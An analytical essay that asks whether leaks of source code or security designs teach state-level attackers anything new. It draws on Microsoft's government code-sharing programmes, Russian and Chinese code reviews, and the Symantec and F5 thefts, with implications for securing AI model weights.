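# Whether the most capable attackers already know what a leak would reveal

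## The argument that a leak tells top-tier attackers nothing new

Software companies and AI developers keep much of their code and most of their security arrangements private. When some of this material gets out, one argument is that little is lost, because the strongest intelligence services already had it and only less capable attackers learn anything. Microsoft came close to this position on 31 December 2020, when it disclosed that the hackers behind the SolarWinds intrusion had read some of its source code. US officials attribute the campaign to Russia, which denies it. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2020), Microsoft said that it does not rely on the secrecy of source code to keep its products secure, and that "our threat models assume that attackers have knowledge of source code". (A threat model is an account of who might attack a system, what they can do and what they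 know.) It concluded that "viewing source code isn't tied to elevation of risk".

Microsoft had practical reasons to take this position. It follows what it calls an "inner source" approach, in which employees across the company can read one another's code, much as anyone can read an open-source project. Secrets are hard to keep in code that so many people can read, so engineers have reason to build products that stay secure even when an outsider reads the code. Some outsiders had already read parts of it with permission. In *SolarWinds Hackers Accessed Microsoft Source Code, Microsoft Says*, a Reuters story on the same news published by VOA, the independent security researcher Matt Tait noted that foreign governments, among others, had access to elements of the code. Microsoft was also addressing worried customers during a large intrusion and had an obvious interest in calming them.

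Andrew Fife of Cycode, an Israeli company that sells protection for source code, took the opposite view in that story. Fife argued that source code is a blueprint that makes attacks far easier to engineer. Cycode had about as much commercial interest in raising alarm as Microsoft had in preventing it. Tait's position is more useful than either because readers can check parts of it. Tait agreed that code can serve attackers as a road map, but doubted that Microsoft had made the common mistake of leaving passwords or cryptographic keys in it, and expected no substantial effect on customers.

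### What can leak

As Tait's remark about passwords implies, a leak can contain different kinds of material. Source code is the human-readable text of a program, from which developers build the running version. A line of it might read `if failed_logins > 5: lock_account()`, and a reader with a little programming knowledge can see that the sixth wrong password locks the account. The binary is the machine-readable version that the company ships to users. There, the comparison with five becomes a few bytes (83 F8 05, say, on a common type of processor), without the names that made the line easy to follow. Specialists can still recover the rule by reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it without its source code or design documents.

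A security architecture is the arrangement of controls that determines who can reach which of an organisation's systems, how the organisation checks access and what it monitors. For example, an AI developer might let staff reach its model weights only through a single gateway that requires a hardware key, and set an alarm for large outgoing transfers. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. An intruder who read a document describing this arrangement would know where the gateway is and how much data trips the alarm, but would still have to get through the gateway.

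An embedded secret is a password, key or token that is stored in code or documents and gives access by itself. For example, a developer might type a database password into a script so that the script can log in unattended. Anyone who finds the password needs hardly any skill to use it, but the owner can cancel it by changing it, which is faster than anyone could change an architecture.

How the material gets out also matters. Anyone can read it after a public leak, whereas a quiet theft gives it to one attacker, and the owner may not know. Microsoft was describing a theft it had detected, and if the American attribution is right, the thief was a state service. The company therefore had no reason to consider what criminals would have done with the same text.

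### Five levels of attacker

In a report on protecting model weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) offered a scale that makes the phrase "the most capable attackers" more precise. The scale grades single operations by the resources that go into them, from operational capacity level 1 (OC1) to 5 (OC5). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reuses the scale for the techniques and know-how behind AI progress.

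| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
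| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
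| OC5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few operations that the strongest states rank highest |

A top-tier attacker is an intelligence service able to run OC4 or OC5 operations, and a weaker attacker is anyone at OC1 to OC3. An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation, so a claim that holds for OC5 may not hold for OC4.

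According to the scale's definitions, the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but OC5 operations are rare even for them. RAND cites a 2013 press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. These are large numbers, but the operations also have to cover foreign ministries, armies, telephone companies and weapons makers. However, a service that can run OC4 operations can also run cheaper ones, which the figure of 100 doesn't include. RAND also points out that once a state has built its tools, it pays much less for one more attack than the full cost of developing them would suggest.

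RAND treats the levels as thresholds along a continuum, and their titles only as examples. When it asked experts how feasible various methods of theft were at each level, they agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, the levels the argument is about.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Microsoft's threat model follows an old idea in cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a survey of military cryptography that set out six requirements for a cipher system. One was that the system should not need to be secret, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Another was that users should be able to remember their keys without notes and change them easily. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, in which security must depend only on the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else as public, including the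 algorithm. Petitcolas adds that any security system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a post from a technology policy centre at Princeton, gives two reasons why keys make good secrets. Owners can use different keys in different places, which limits the damage when one gets out, and if the keys are random, they can calculate how much work it would take to guess one. An organisation, however, cannot easily vary its security architecture from one office to the next, and nobody can calculate how long an intruder would need to infer it. Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore close to a guarantee for a cipher designer but more like a goal for the head of security at an AI developer.

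*Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, a 1949 paper by the mathematician Claude Shannon, assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used". Shannon adopted this assumption because it made the problem mathematically tractable, was "pessimistic and hence safe", and was realistic in the long run, since a designer must expect the enemy to find the system out eventually.

Shannon added that the assumption is weaker than it looks. Suppose an analyst intercepts a message and does not know which of three types of cipher produced it. The analyst can treat the type as one more part of the key and assign each type a probability. If the three types have similar numbers of keys, not knowing the type triples the number of possibilities. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet according to a fixed scrambling, already has 26 × 25 × … × 1 keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so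 tripling the possibilities makes little difference.

### A rule for designers and a claim about the world

None of this is a claim that any particular enemy knows the system. In the RISKS Forum (2009), a digest on the dangers of computing, the computer scientist Steve Bellovin passed on a remark by a former official of the US National Security Agency's computer security centre, who said the standard assumption there was that serial number 1 of any new device went to the Kremlin. The same story appears in an exchange on the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2009), whose participants treated the safekeeping of keys as a separate problem. The agency didn't need evidence of a delivery to assume this, because overestimating what an enemy knows wastes some effort, while underestimating it results in an insecure device.

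Kerckhoffs's principle advises designers to assume that the enemy knows the system. This can be excellent advice even when the enemy knows nothing, so citing it after a leak is not evidence of who had the material beforehand. "The Kremlin has this device" is a factual claim about a particular device on a particular date, and anyone who makes it should provide evidence.

The rule is also compatible with exposure helping attackers. Bellovin added that once a design can survive exposure, there is nothing wrong with trying to keep it secret, because secrecy gives the enemy another hurdle. British codebreakers working on the German Enigma machine faced such a hurdle because they did not know how the keyboard connected to the rotors. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) extends Kerckhoffs's idea from ciphers to security in general and to AI. It concedes that hiding a well-built system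 may make its weaknesses harder to find, but considers it a mistake to rely on hiding it.

The same paper observes that nobody knows how to build perfect systems, which is a problem for Microsoft's conclusion that reading the code adds no risk. Microsoft's engineers may well have assumed that attackers would be informed, but the conclusion follows only if the engineers left no flaw that the code would make easier to find.

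Public remarks about AI developers also tend to blur the line between secrets that could be stolen and secrets that have been. In March 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen called American AI labs the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese", and Elon Musk agreed that it would "certainly be easy for a state actor to steal their IP" (Hetzner, 2024, *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*). Andreessen was partly mocking the case for closed development. Two years later, his venture capital firm's blurb for a podcast episode called secrecy at Google and OpenAI "always a delusion", on the ground that both employ many Chinese nationals (a16z, 2026, *Ben Horowitz*). Neither piece reports a theft from an AI lab. Musk's remark is about how easy a theft would be, and the blurb infers a loss of secrets from the nationality of staff, which is not evidence that any of them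 passed anything on. The firm also argues for open-source AI, a case that looks stronger if secrecy is hopeless.

### The four premises

To conclude that a particular leak taught top-tier attackers nothing, and that only weaker attackers gained, one needs four claims:

1. Access: top-tier attackers have ways to get the material.
2. Use: they used those ways on this target.
3. Currency: what they hold is complete and current.
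4. Gap: weaker attackers lack the material and could use it.

Attackers might already have access to a design through agreements under which companies show material to governments, through hacking or insiders, or by studying it from outside. To disprove the access premise for a given design, one would have to show that no government inspects it, no product gives it away, no intrusion could reach it, and no foreign service could recruit an employee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues indicate how hard this is. They describe even the highest of their five security levels cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. The level below is a system that can likely stop most OC4 operations. A well-defended developer might therefore disprove the premise for OC4 attackers but not for OC5 attackers.

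The use premise is false if the service never tried to steal the design, or tried and failed. The best evidence against it would come from the service's own files, such as a request for the design dated shortly before the leak. Clean logs at the victim would be much weaker evidence. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted reported that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. This makes the premise hard to falsify from outside, and just as hard to support, because an undetected theft and no theft look the same to the owner.

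Even after a proven theft, the attackers' copy may be out of date. The hackers who read Microsoft's code downloaded source code for Azure, Exchange and Intune, according to CRN's *SolarWinds Hackers Kept Going After Microsoft Until January*, but those are three product lines out of a very large range, and programmers change code all the time. A single important difference between the stolen copy and the leaked one is enough to falsify the premise that the attackers already know what leaked. For example, if a developer moved its model weights behind a new gateway last month and the leaked document describes that gateway, a two-year-old copy of the plans would not include it. The natural way to check for such differences is to compare the owner's record of changes with the date of the last known theft.

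Prior knowledge is the chance that a given attacker already had usable, current knowledge of what leaked. It equals the chances of access, use and currency multiplied together. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming that the ones before it are, prior knowledge is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. The figure applies to only one attacker, because a design that one intelligence service stole years ago may still be new to another.

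The gap premise is that weaker attackers lack the leaked material and would gain from reading it, and either half could be false. Weaker attackers may already have the material, for instance because criminals were trading it before it became public. Or they may lack it but gain nothing from reading it, because the owner has cancelled every embedded secret or because they don't have the skill to find a zero-day (a vulnerability for which the maker has not yet issued a fix) in unfamiliar code. If the premise is true, the leak has made some attackers more dangerous, and "little is lost" follows only if those attackers do not matter much. It would be strange for a maker of consumer software to believe that, because criminals are among the main threats to its customers. The belief is more natural for an AI developer whose chief worry is that a foreign state will steal its model weights.

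## Source code that governments are shown by agreement or by law

Access is the easiest of the four premises to establish when the company itself has shown the material to a foreign government. Microsoft has shown source code to foreign governments since 2003, and Russia and China were among the first to get access. Russia has also made foreign companies submit security products for inspection before selling them there, and China requires companies to tell the state about the flaws they find.

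### Microsoft's Government Security Program

On 14 January 2003, Microsoft announced the Government Security Program (GSP), which offered national governments free, controlled access to Windows source code so that they could check the system's security for themselves (Microsoft, 2003). Microsoft also had a commercial reason, because some governments were interested in Linux, an operating system whose source code anyone can read. In the launch statement, the head of Atlas, a Russian state technical centre, said that the lack of source code had made the Russian authorities less willing to use Microsoft products.

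Microsoft meant the GSP mainly for central national agencies that treat security as a core priority, and steered local agencies towards a different scheme (Bekker, 2003, *Microsoft Opens Source Code to Some Governments*). By 2010 the programme was open to more than 65 markets whose intellectual property rules met international standards (Governance Now, *Microsoft to provide source codes to Russia*). These criteria favour agencies that know how to exploit a flaw, because in many countries the body that protects government computers is part of an intelligence service or works closely with one.

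Microsoft says staff at member agencies can log in to a web portal called Code Center Premium to browse and search read-only source code for Windows, Office, SharePoint (for sharing documents), Exchange (for email) and SQL Server (for databases). For a closer look, they can visit a Transparency Center, a secure site for inspecting and analysing code, but they typically have to review the code online first. Microsoft's current description of the programme, *Government Security Program*, lists four such centres. Members can also get technical documents, data about threats and vulnerabilities, and meetings with Microsoft's engineers.

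Microsoft suggests using the portal to "look for or validate vulnerabilities", among other things. An agency that finds a vulnerability can report it, which makes everyone's copy of Windows safer, or keep it for its own hackers.

Microsoft also limits what it shows. It describes the code on the portal as "select" source code, and in 2003 it made access to its cryptographic tools subject to US export controls. The products it names don't include Azure or Intune, two of the three product lines whose code the SolarWinds hackers downloaded, although it names those products only as examples. None of the programme's offerings covers Microsoft's own security architecture. Governments ask to inspect what they are going to buy, which doesn't include a company's internal defences. An AI developer's security architecture isn't for sale either, so agreements of this kind do little to support the access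 premise there, even if some developers let outside evaluators in.

### Russia and China as members

Atlas signed for Russia with authorisation from the Federal Agency for Governmental Communication and Information, which Network Computing's *Microsoft Reveals Source Code To Russia* describes as Russia's version of the US National Security Agency. China joined in February 2003 through CNITSEC, which reviews software for the government. Berniker (2003) reported in *Gates Lets China Peek Through Windows* that the access would be partial and cover Windows 2000, Windows XP, Windows Server 2003 and Windows CE.

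Adam Kozy, a China analyst who used to work for the FBI, said in his *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2022) that CNITSEC was formed in 1998 by the technical bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian spy agency. State documents from 2009 to 2013 show the same man running both. The premise that capable attackers had access to the source code is therefore about as well supported as it could be for the Windows code of the 2000s, because Microsoft's counterparts in both countries worked for intelligence services or alongside them.

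In 2010 Microsoft extended the Russian agreement to Windows 7, Windows Server 2008 R2, Office 2010 and SQL Server. The Moscow Times' *Microsoft Opens Windows for FSB*, which draws on the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reports that officials from Atlas and the Federal Security Service (FSB), the main successor to the KGB, could now share their conclusions about the code with other state bodies, including people who had never read it. State contracts brought in about 10 percent of Microsoft's Russian revenue at the time. Global Voices' *Microsoft Representative ‘Would Be Glad’ To Provide FSB with Skype Source Code* (2011) reports that a year later, after a remark about Skype by the head of its Russian business caused confusion, Microsoft said it had provided the FSB with source code for many years.

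The programme has kept growing. Soon after Microsoft opened a Transparency Center in Brussels, eWeek's *NATO Signs Onto Microsoft's Government Security Program* reported a total of 44 agencies from 26 governments and international organisations. Microsoft counted almost 70 agencies from almost 40 members when it announced a centre in Beijing in 2016. It now counts more than 100 agencies from over 40 members, so most of the recent growth is in the number of agencies per member.

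It is not clear whether Russia and China are still among them. In August 2025 Microsoft confirmed that it had closed its centres in China. A spokesman said that they had "long been retired" and that nobody had visited one since 2019, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). But the portal is separate from the centres, and Horizon Advisory's *Microsoft in China*, a consultancy report very critical of the company, found no public evidence that Microsoft had formally cancelled the underlying agreement. Microsoft suspended sales in Russia in March 2022 and said it would reduce its presence there "until it's gone completely", according to The Record's *Microsoft to freeze license extensions for Russian companies*.

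It seems unlikely that Microsoft kept showing the FSB how Windows works after it stopped selling Windows to Russia, but outsiders can't easily check, because Microsoft leaves it to each government to disclose its membership of the programme. The dates when access ended matter to the premise that attackers' knowledge is current. If China's reviewers lost all access in 2019, they have learned nothing from the programme about code written since.

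### Allchin's warning in court

In May 2002, eight months before the GSP began, Jim Allchin, Microsoft's group vice president for platforms, told a federal court that disclosure could endanger the United States. He was testifying in the antitrust case against the company. Nine states and the District of Columbia wanted the judge to make Microsoft share more technical information with competitors, in particular its protocols and APIs (the rules by which programs communicate with one another and with Windows). Allchin argued that hackers' efforts to break into networks were a matter of national security because the Defense Department and the US forces in Afghanistan used Windows (Carlson 2002, *Allchin*).

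Allchin then conceded that Microsoft planned to withhold at least one protocol and two APIs under a security exemption in its proposed settlement with the Justice Department. The protocol belonged to Message Queuing, a Windows component that passes messages between programs, and contained a coding mistake that would threaten the security of business systems if Microsoft disclosed it. Allchin declined to elaborate and regretted mentioning Message Queuing at all.

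By the following February, Microsoft had agreed to show Windows source code to Russia and China. The Moscow Times dates the Russian agreement to 2002, the year of the testimony. This looks inconsistent, because the company let foreign security agencies read the code after telling a judge that American competitors could not safely learn how some parts of Windows communicate.

Microsoft could reply that controlled viewing is very different from publication. Information that many competitors use to build products is hard to keep from hackers. A GSP member reads the code under a licence, and a criminal in another country learns nothing from that reading. The material also differed, since the court was considering protocols and APIs for competitors, while the GSP offered source code to governments.

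This reply works well for viruses and software piracy, which Allchin said the exemption was meant to deal with. It is much weaker for the forces in Afghanistan. Intelligence services are among the attackers best able to break into military networks, and controlled viewing shows them the code while keeping it from nearly everyone else. A reviewer at Atlas could have found the Message Queuing mistake if Microsoft had not yet fixed it and the code on show included it. Both positions suited Microsoft commercially, since it gained from keeping information from competitors and from reassuring governments that might buy Windows.

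### Russia's mandatory reviews

Microsoft chose to set up the GSP, but companies that wanted to sell security products in Russia had less choice. A Reuters investigation in June 2017, carried by The Japan Times, found that Cisco, IBM, SAP and others were letting the Russian authorities review the source code of products such as firewalls, antivirus programs and software containing encryption. Russia had been asking for more of these reviews since 2014, saying it wanted to make sure that foreign spy agencies had not hidden back doors in the products. That is a reasonable worry, and Britain has had Huawei's code inspected for similar reasons.

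The best-documented review was of ArcSight, a product then owned by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). ArcSight collects activity records from an organisation's computers and alerts analysts to suspicious patterns, such as many failed logins within a few seconds. The US military used it widely, including on its network for secret information. According to *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017), a Reuters story published by Fortune, HPE needed a certificate from the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC), a Russian defence agency, to sell ArcSight to Russia's public sector. FSTEC left the inspection to Echelon, a private company that had close ties to the Russian military and was also an official testing laboratory for the FSB.

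Echelon's staff inspected the code in 2016 at an HPE research centre outside Russia. HPE said it supervised them closely and let no code leave the building, and that its source code and products were therefore "in no way compromised". Echelon's president, Alexey Markov, told Reuters that he had to report any vulnerabilities to the Russian government, but did so only after telling the developer and getting its permission. FSTEC likewise said its laboratories inform the developer first and then report to a government database of threats. Markov said that "if a vulnerability is found, everyone is happy", because the laboratory has shown its skill and the developer can fix the mistake.

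This arrangement makes it hard to copy the code, but does much less to stop a reviewer from learning from it. Suppose an inspector noticed that ArcSight stopped reading a log file whenever a username was longer than 256 characters. The inspector could remember that without copying any code, and an attacker who knew it could hide from the software meant to detect attacks. The promise to tell the developer first helps only if the laboratory reports everything it finds. Echelon's directors wrote in 2014 that they had found vulnerabilities in half of the software they reviewed.

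Six former US intelligence officials, along with former ArcSight employees and independent experts, told Reuters that the review could help Russia find weaknesses in the product. Alan Paller, who founded the security training organisation SANS Institute, was less worried, pointing out that an attacker would still have to get past firewalls and other defences before they could use a flaw in ArcSight. HPE had not told the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks about the review, so the Pentagon could not judge the risk. The agency's contracts did not specifically require vendors to disclose such reviews.

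Rob Joyce, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, also called such reviews "problematic", according to Fortune's *White House Official Warns U.S. Tech Companies Against Doing This* (2017). Joyce, a former National Security Agency hacker, worried more about competitors copying the technology than about spies finding flaws in it.

Some companies refused to take part. In early 2016 Symantec, which makes antivirus software, decided to reject all source code reviews that governments demand as a condition of entering a market. Its chief executive later said the company feared for the security of its products. McAfee, a competitor that had let Echelon read its code in a clean room (a secure site where reviewers cannot copy anything), stopped in 2017 after separating from Intel. Another Reuters story, Fortune's *McAfee’s Latest Decision Could Change the Way Foreign Governments Conduct Cyber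 Warfare* (2017), reports that McAfee attributed the change to new processes that suited an independent company, and said it had no evidence of a security issue related to the reviews. These decisions show that at least one vendor thought the risk outweighed the sales, but not that a review had done any harm.

### Early warning of flaws

Receiving a description of a vulnerability is much quicker than finding one by reading source code, and Microsoft sends such descriptions to security companies through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Members used to get them at least 24 hours before Microsoft released the fix publicly, so that they could update their own products in time to protect customers. At least a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the programme in 2025.

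Microsoft has suspected leaks from it several times. Claims Journal, which carried Bloomberg's reporting, lists three cases:

- In 2012 Microsoft accused Hangzhou DPtech, a Chinese network security company, of breaking its non-disclosure agreement and revealing information about a major Windows vulnerability.
- In 2021 it suspected at least two other Chinese members of leaking details of flaws in Exchange before a worldwide hacking campaign, which it blamed on a Chinese espionage group called Hafnium.
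- In 2025 it investigated whether a leak had led to attacks on SharePoint servers. The attackers, whom Microsoft described as Chinese state-sponsored hackers, breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the US agency that designs and maintains nuclear weapons.

The evidence in the last two cases is circumstantial. In 2021, several other groups soon used Hafnium's exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), and Kozy thought some of them probably had it before Microsoft released the fix. Some of these groups had suspected links to the MSS and others to the Chinese military, which Kozy took as a hint that they shared vulnerabilities through a domestic network. In 2025, experts similarly pointed to the timing of the attacks and the number of groups attacking at once, according to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025).

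A MAPP leak would explain this, but there are other possible explanations. Microsoft shows SharePoint's source code to GSP members. Horizon Advisory, citing the news organisation ProPublica, also notes that Microsoft had engineers in China fixing bugs in the version of SharePoint that customers run on their own servers. Microsoft said only that it had "multiple working theories".

In July 2025 it nevertheless limited what it sends to members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. Those members no longer receive proof-of-concept code, a small program that demonstrates a flaw. They get a general written description instead, and only when the fix comes out. Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne called this a "fantastic change". But Kozy told The Wire China that having Chinese members was still good because it helps the United States see more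 of what China can do.

A 2021 Chinese rule requires any company or researcher who identifies a vulnerability to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The information is also shared with the Beijing office of the MSS's technical bureau, the same bureau that formed CNITSEC. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, calls this sharing "particularly concerning." The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) concludes that the MSS exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government.

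Vulnerability reports give China a different kind of knowledge from source code. A fresh report describes a specific flaw that a skilled team can quickly turn into an attack, but it loses much of its value once customers install the fix. Reading source code gives a general understanding of how the product works, which lasts longer, but the reader still has to find the flaws. A state that has both can use the code to understand a report faster. Neither the rule nor MAPP shows that China has a complete copy of any product's source code.

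### The Symantec code of 2012

Once a government has a company's code, someone may steal it from the government. In January 2012 a group calling itself the Lords of Dharmaraja announced that it had source code for Symantec's antivirus products. The group said it had taken the code from Indian military intelligence servers (Owano, 2012, *Indian hacker lords have Symantec antivirus code*). Symantec confirmed that a segment of code from two older business products was genuine. It said the hackers had got the code from a third party and that its own network had not been breached.

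About two weeks later Symantec changed its account. It now believed that the code came from a theft in 2006, in which the thieves took the source code for pcAnywhere, a remote-control program, and for the then-current versions of several Norton products. SecurityWeek's *Symantec Says Norton Source Code Was Stolen in 2006 Attack* quotes a spokesman who said Norton customers faced no increased danger because the code was old, although pcAnywhere customers might face a "slightly increased security risk". IT Pro's *Symantec* reports that the code was stolen from Symantec's own network and that the company could not confirm how the intruders got in. Symantec had not disclosed the theft in 2006, so it had either kept quiet for more than five years or not known that its code was missing.

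The hackers' story and Symantec's second account are compatible. Symantec worked out when the code left its network, but many others, including Indian intelligence, could have obtained a copy in the following years. The hackers could equally have invented the Indian servers to make their announcement more interesting. Even if the servers held the code, no public evidence shows that Symantec had given it to India for inspection. The case is therefore weak evidence that governments lose code that companies entrust to them.

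It is better evidence of how code ages. Kevin McAleavey, a security researcher who examined the antivirus code, called it a "museum exhibit". The pcAnywhere code was just as old, but one of the hackers announced on Twitter that he was making it available to other hackers to exploit. Later that month, Symantec advised customers to disable pcAnywhere until it had fixed the known vulnerabilities. Whoever stole the code in 2006 had presumably been able to look for those flaws for years, but Symantec gave this advice only when many more people could do so.

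### Whether anyone has traced an attack to permitted access

The main public claim of this kind concerns CVE-2018-0802, a flaw in Microsoft Office. CrowdStrike's *Two Birds, One STONE PANDA* (2018) argued that CNITSEC's role in reviewing foreign code had given it access to Microsoft's source code and had led to a Chinese hacking group using the flaw a month before it became public. Kozy repeated the example in 2022 and identified the group as a known MSS contractor. Kozy also thought CNITSEC was "likely" picking out valuable vulnerabilities as early as 2003, when it first received the code. Horizon Advisory goes further and concludes that source code access likely helped China discover and exploit the flaw.

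The details don't fit this conclusion well. CrowdStrike itself credits the discovery to Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company. If that is right, the MSS could have learned of the flaw from the company's report, without needing source code. Microsoft also received seven separate reports of the flaw, according to 0patch's *The Bug That Killed Equation Editor* (2018), so finding it evidently did not require privileged access.

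Microsoft may no longer have had the relevant source code to show. The flaw was in Equation Editor, an Office component that had not changed since November 2000. When Microsoft fixed a closely related flaw there in November 2017, its engineers appear to have edited the binary by hand. That is very difficult, and nobody would normally do it if they could change the source code and rebuild the program. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Manually Patched Office Component* mentions a suggestion that the company had lost the source. Microsoft declined to comment. CNITSEC may have seen the code years earlier, since Microsoft extended its Chinese agreement to Office in 2007, but no one has produced evidence that it did.

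Horizon Advisory also lists other suspected Chinese attacks that used zero-days in Microsoft products, but accepts that they probably did not all depend on source code. In one, the attackers reused hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Nobody Reuters interviewed about the Russian review of ArcSight knew of any hack that the review had made possible.

No one has publicly traced an attack to source code that a company agreed to show a government, at least not with evidence that rules out more ordinary explanations. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened. Investigators who recover an exploit can usually work out which flaw it uses, but not whether its maker found the flaw in a Transparency Center, in another company's report or by studying the binary. To settle that, they would probably need the reviewers' notes or testimony from someone who worked with them.

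## Source code and designs taken by hacking and by insiders

When a government reads code by agreement, the company decides what to show and normally withholds the design of its own defences. A state that wants the rest has to hack into the company or recruit someone who works there. Several such thefts are public, and they show that attackers can get this material even from some very well-defended organisations. They fit less well with the claim that these attackers already know what a leak would reveal, because the thieves often spent months or years getting the material.

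### The theft from F5

The company F5 makes BIG-IP products, which sit between the internet and an organisation's applications, spread traffic across servers and help keep attackers out. Claims Journal's *Hackers Had Been Lurking in Cyber Firm F5 Systems Since 2023* (2025) reports that F5's customers include government agencies and 85 percent of the Fortune 500. Anyone who can break into BIG-IP therefore has a way into many networks.

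On 9 August 2025, F5 learned that hackers working for a state were inside its systems. According to F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, they had "long-term, persistent access" to the BIG-IP development environment and to the platform where engineers keep their technical notes. They copied portions of the BIG-IP source code, information about flaws that F5 was still working on, and configuration details for a small percentage of customers. F5 found no evidence that they had altered its code, read the code of NGINX (its web server software), or taken anything from its financial or customer support systems. F5 published this on 15 October, after the US Justice Department decided in September that a delay was warranted.

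F5 did not name the state, but Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Hackers Blamed for Severe Breach at US Cyber Firm F5* (2025) cites unnamed people who blamed hackers backed by China. A Chinese official called the claim groundless. Claims Journal's sources, whom F5 had briefed, said the hackers broke in during late 2023 through F5's own software, which the company had left exposed to the internet despite advising its customers not to do so. They then moved to the company's virtual machines and did almost nothing for more than a year. Logs are expensive to store, and many companies delete them after about a year, so the hackers could wait until the record of their break-in was gone.

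Like the vulnerability reports that China collects, the stolen notes on unfixed flaws were useful immediately but went out of date faster than the source code. F5's October update addressed 44 vulnerabilities, according to Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm. Of the stolen material, the customer files are the closest to a security architecture. A file might record which of a bank's applications sit behind BIG-IP and how the bank checks logins to them. That would help an intruder plan an attack but would not give them access.

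On the day F5 disclosed the breach, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an emergency directive to civilian federal agencies. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025), a notice to companies that sell cloud services to the government, quotes CISA's warning that the stolen code "could provide that threat actor with a technical advantage". CISA expected the hackers to look for logical mistakes and zero-days by reading the code and watching the program run. The full directive, circulated by the French security team CERT-Renater as *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN703* (2025), gave agencies a week to update the main BIG-IP products and until 31 October to update F5's other devices. Agencies also had to list every F5 device they owned, disconnect public-facing ones that F5 no longer supported, and install all later updates within a week of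 release.

CISA evidently disagreed with Microsoft's view that reading source code adds no risk. However, its directive is only limited evidence against that view, because the thieves had notes on unfixed flaws as well as code, and a one-week deadline makes more sense as a response to the notes. Like a cipher designer, CISA also had reason to overestimate what the enemy knew, since a false alarm would take up only some of the agencies' working hours.

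### Attacks on BIG-IP since the theft

The best candidate for an attack that used the stolen material exploited CVE-2025-53521, a flaw in Access Policy Manager, the part of BIG-IP that controls who can reach an organisation's applications. F5 fixed the flaw in October 2025 and described it as a denial-of-service flaw, meaning that an attacker could interrupt traffic but not take control. In March 2026 F5 learned that attackers were using it to run their own commands on BIG-IP devices without logging in, and raised its severity score from 7.5 to 9.8 out of 10.

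Beazley Security (2026), part of an insurance group, wrote that the attackers "appear to have used the stolen data" and said it had predicted this. The Stack (2026), a technology news site, more cautiously reported the theft as background to the attacks, without claiming that the theft had led to them.

Beazley could be right. F5 disclosed the flaw and the theft on the same day, so the thieves may well have had its notes on the flaw. But F5's engineers believed the flaw could only interrupt traffic, and presumably wrote that in their notes. Whoever turned it into a way to take over devices understood it better than F5 did. The stolen source code would have helped, but so would the October update, which anyone with a BIG-IP licence could compare with the previous version to see what F5 had changed.

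The date of the first attack would help settle this. If attackers used the flaw before 15 October, when hardly anyone outside F5 should have known about it, the thieves would be the main suspects. Many other groups could have carried out attacks that began in, say, January. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) reports that F5's advisory gives only the date of discovery, and that attackers may have got into some devices before the owners installed the fix.

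Later discoveries have not filled this gap. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers deploy Linux rootkit on F5 BIG-IP APM devices*, describes malware that the security company Sophos analysed. It hides in a hacked device's memory, where tools that scan files are unlikely to find it, and a companion program lets the infection survive upgrades to BIG-IP. F5 has linked related activity to CVE-2025-53521. The malware's makers obviously knew BIG-IP well, but they could have learned most of what it relies on, such as the names of the web pages it hides behind, from any installed copy.

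In September 2026 F5 disclosed another flaw in APM, a zero-day that attackers were already using to run commands on devices that issue access tokens to applications. The Hacker News' *F5 Patches Critical BIG-IP APM Zero-Day Exploited for Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that neither F5's record of the flaw nor CISA's identifies the attackers or their victims. The attackers may have found the flaw without the stolen code, since BIG-IP had zero-days before the theft, although CISA had feared that the code would be used to find more.

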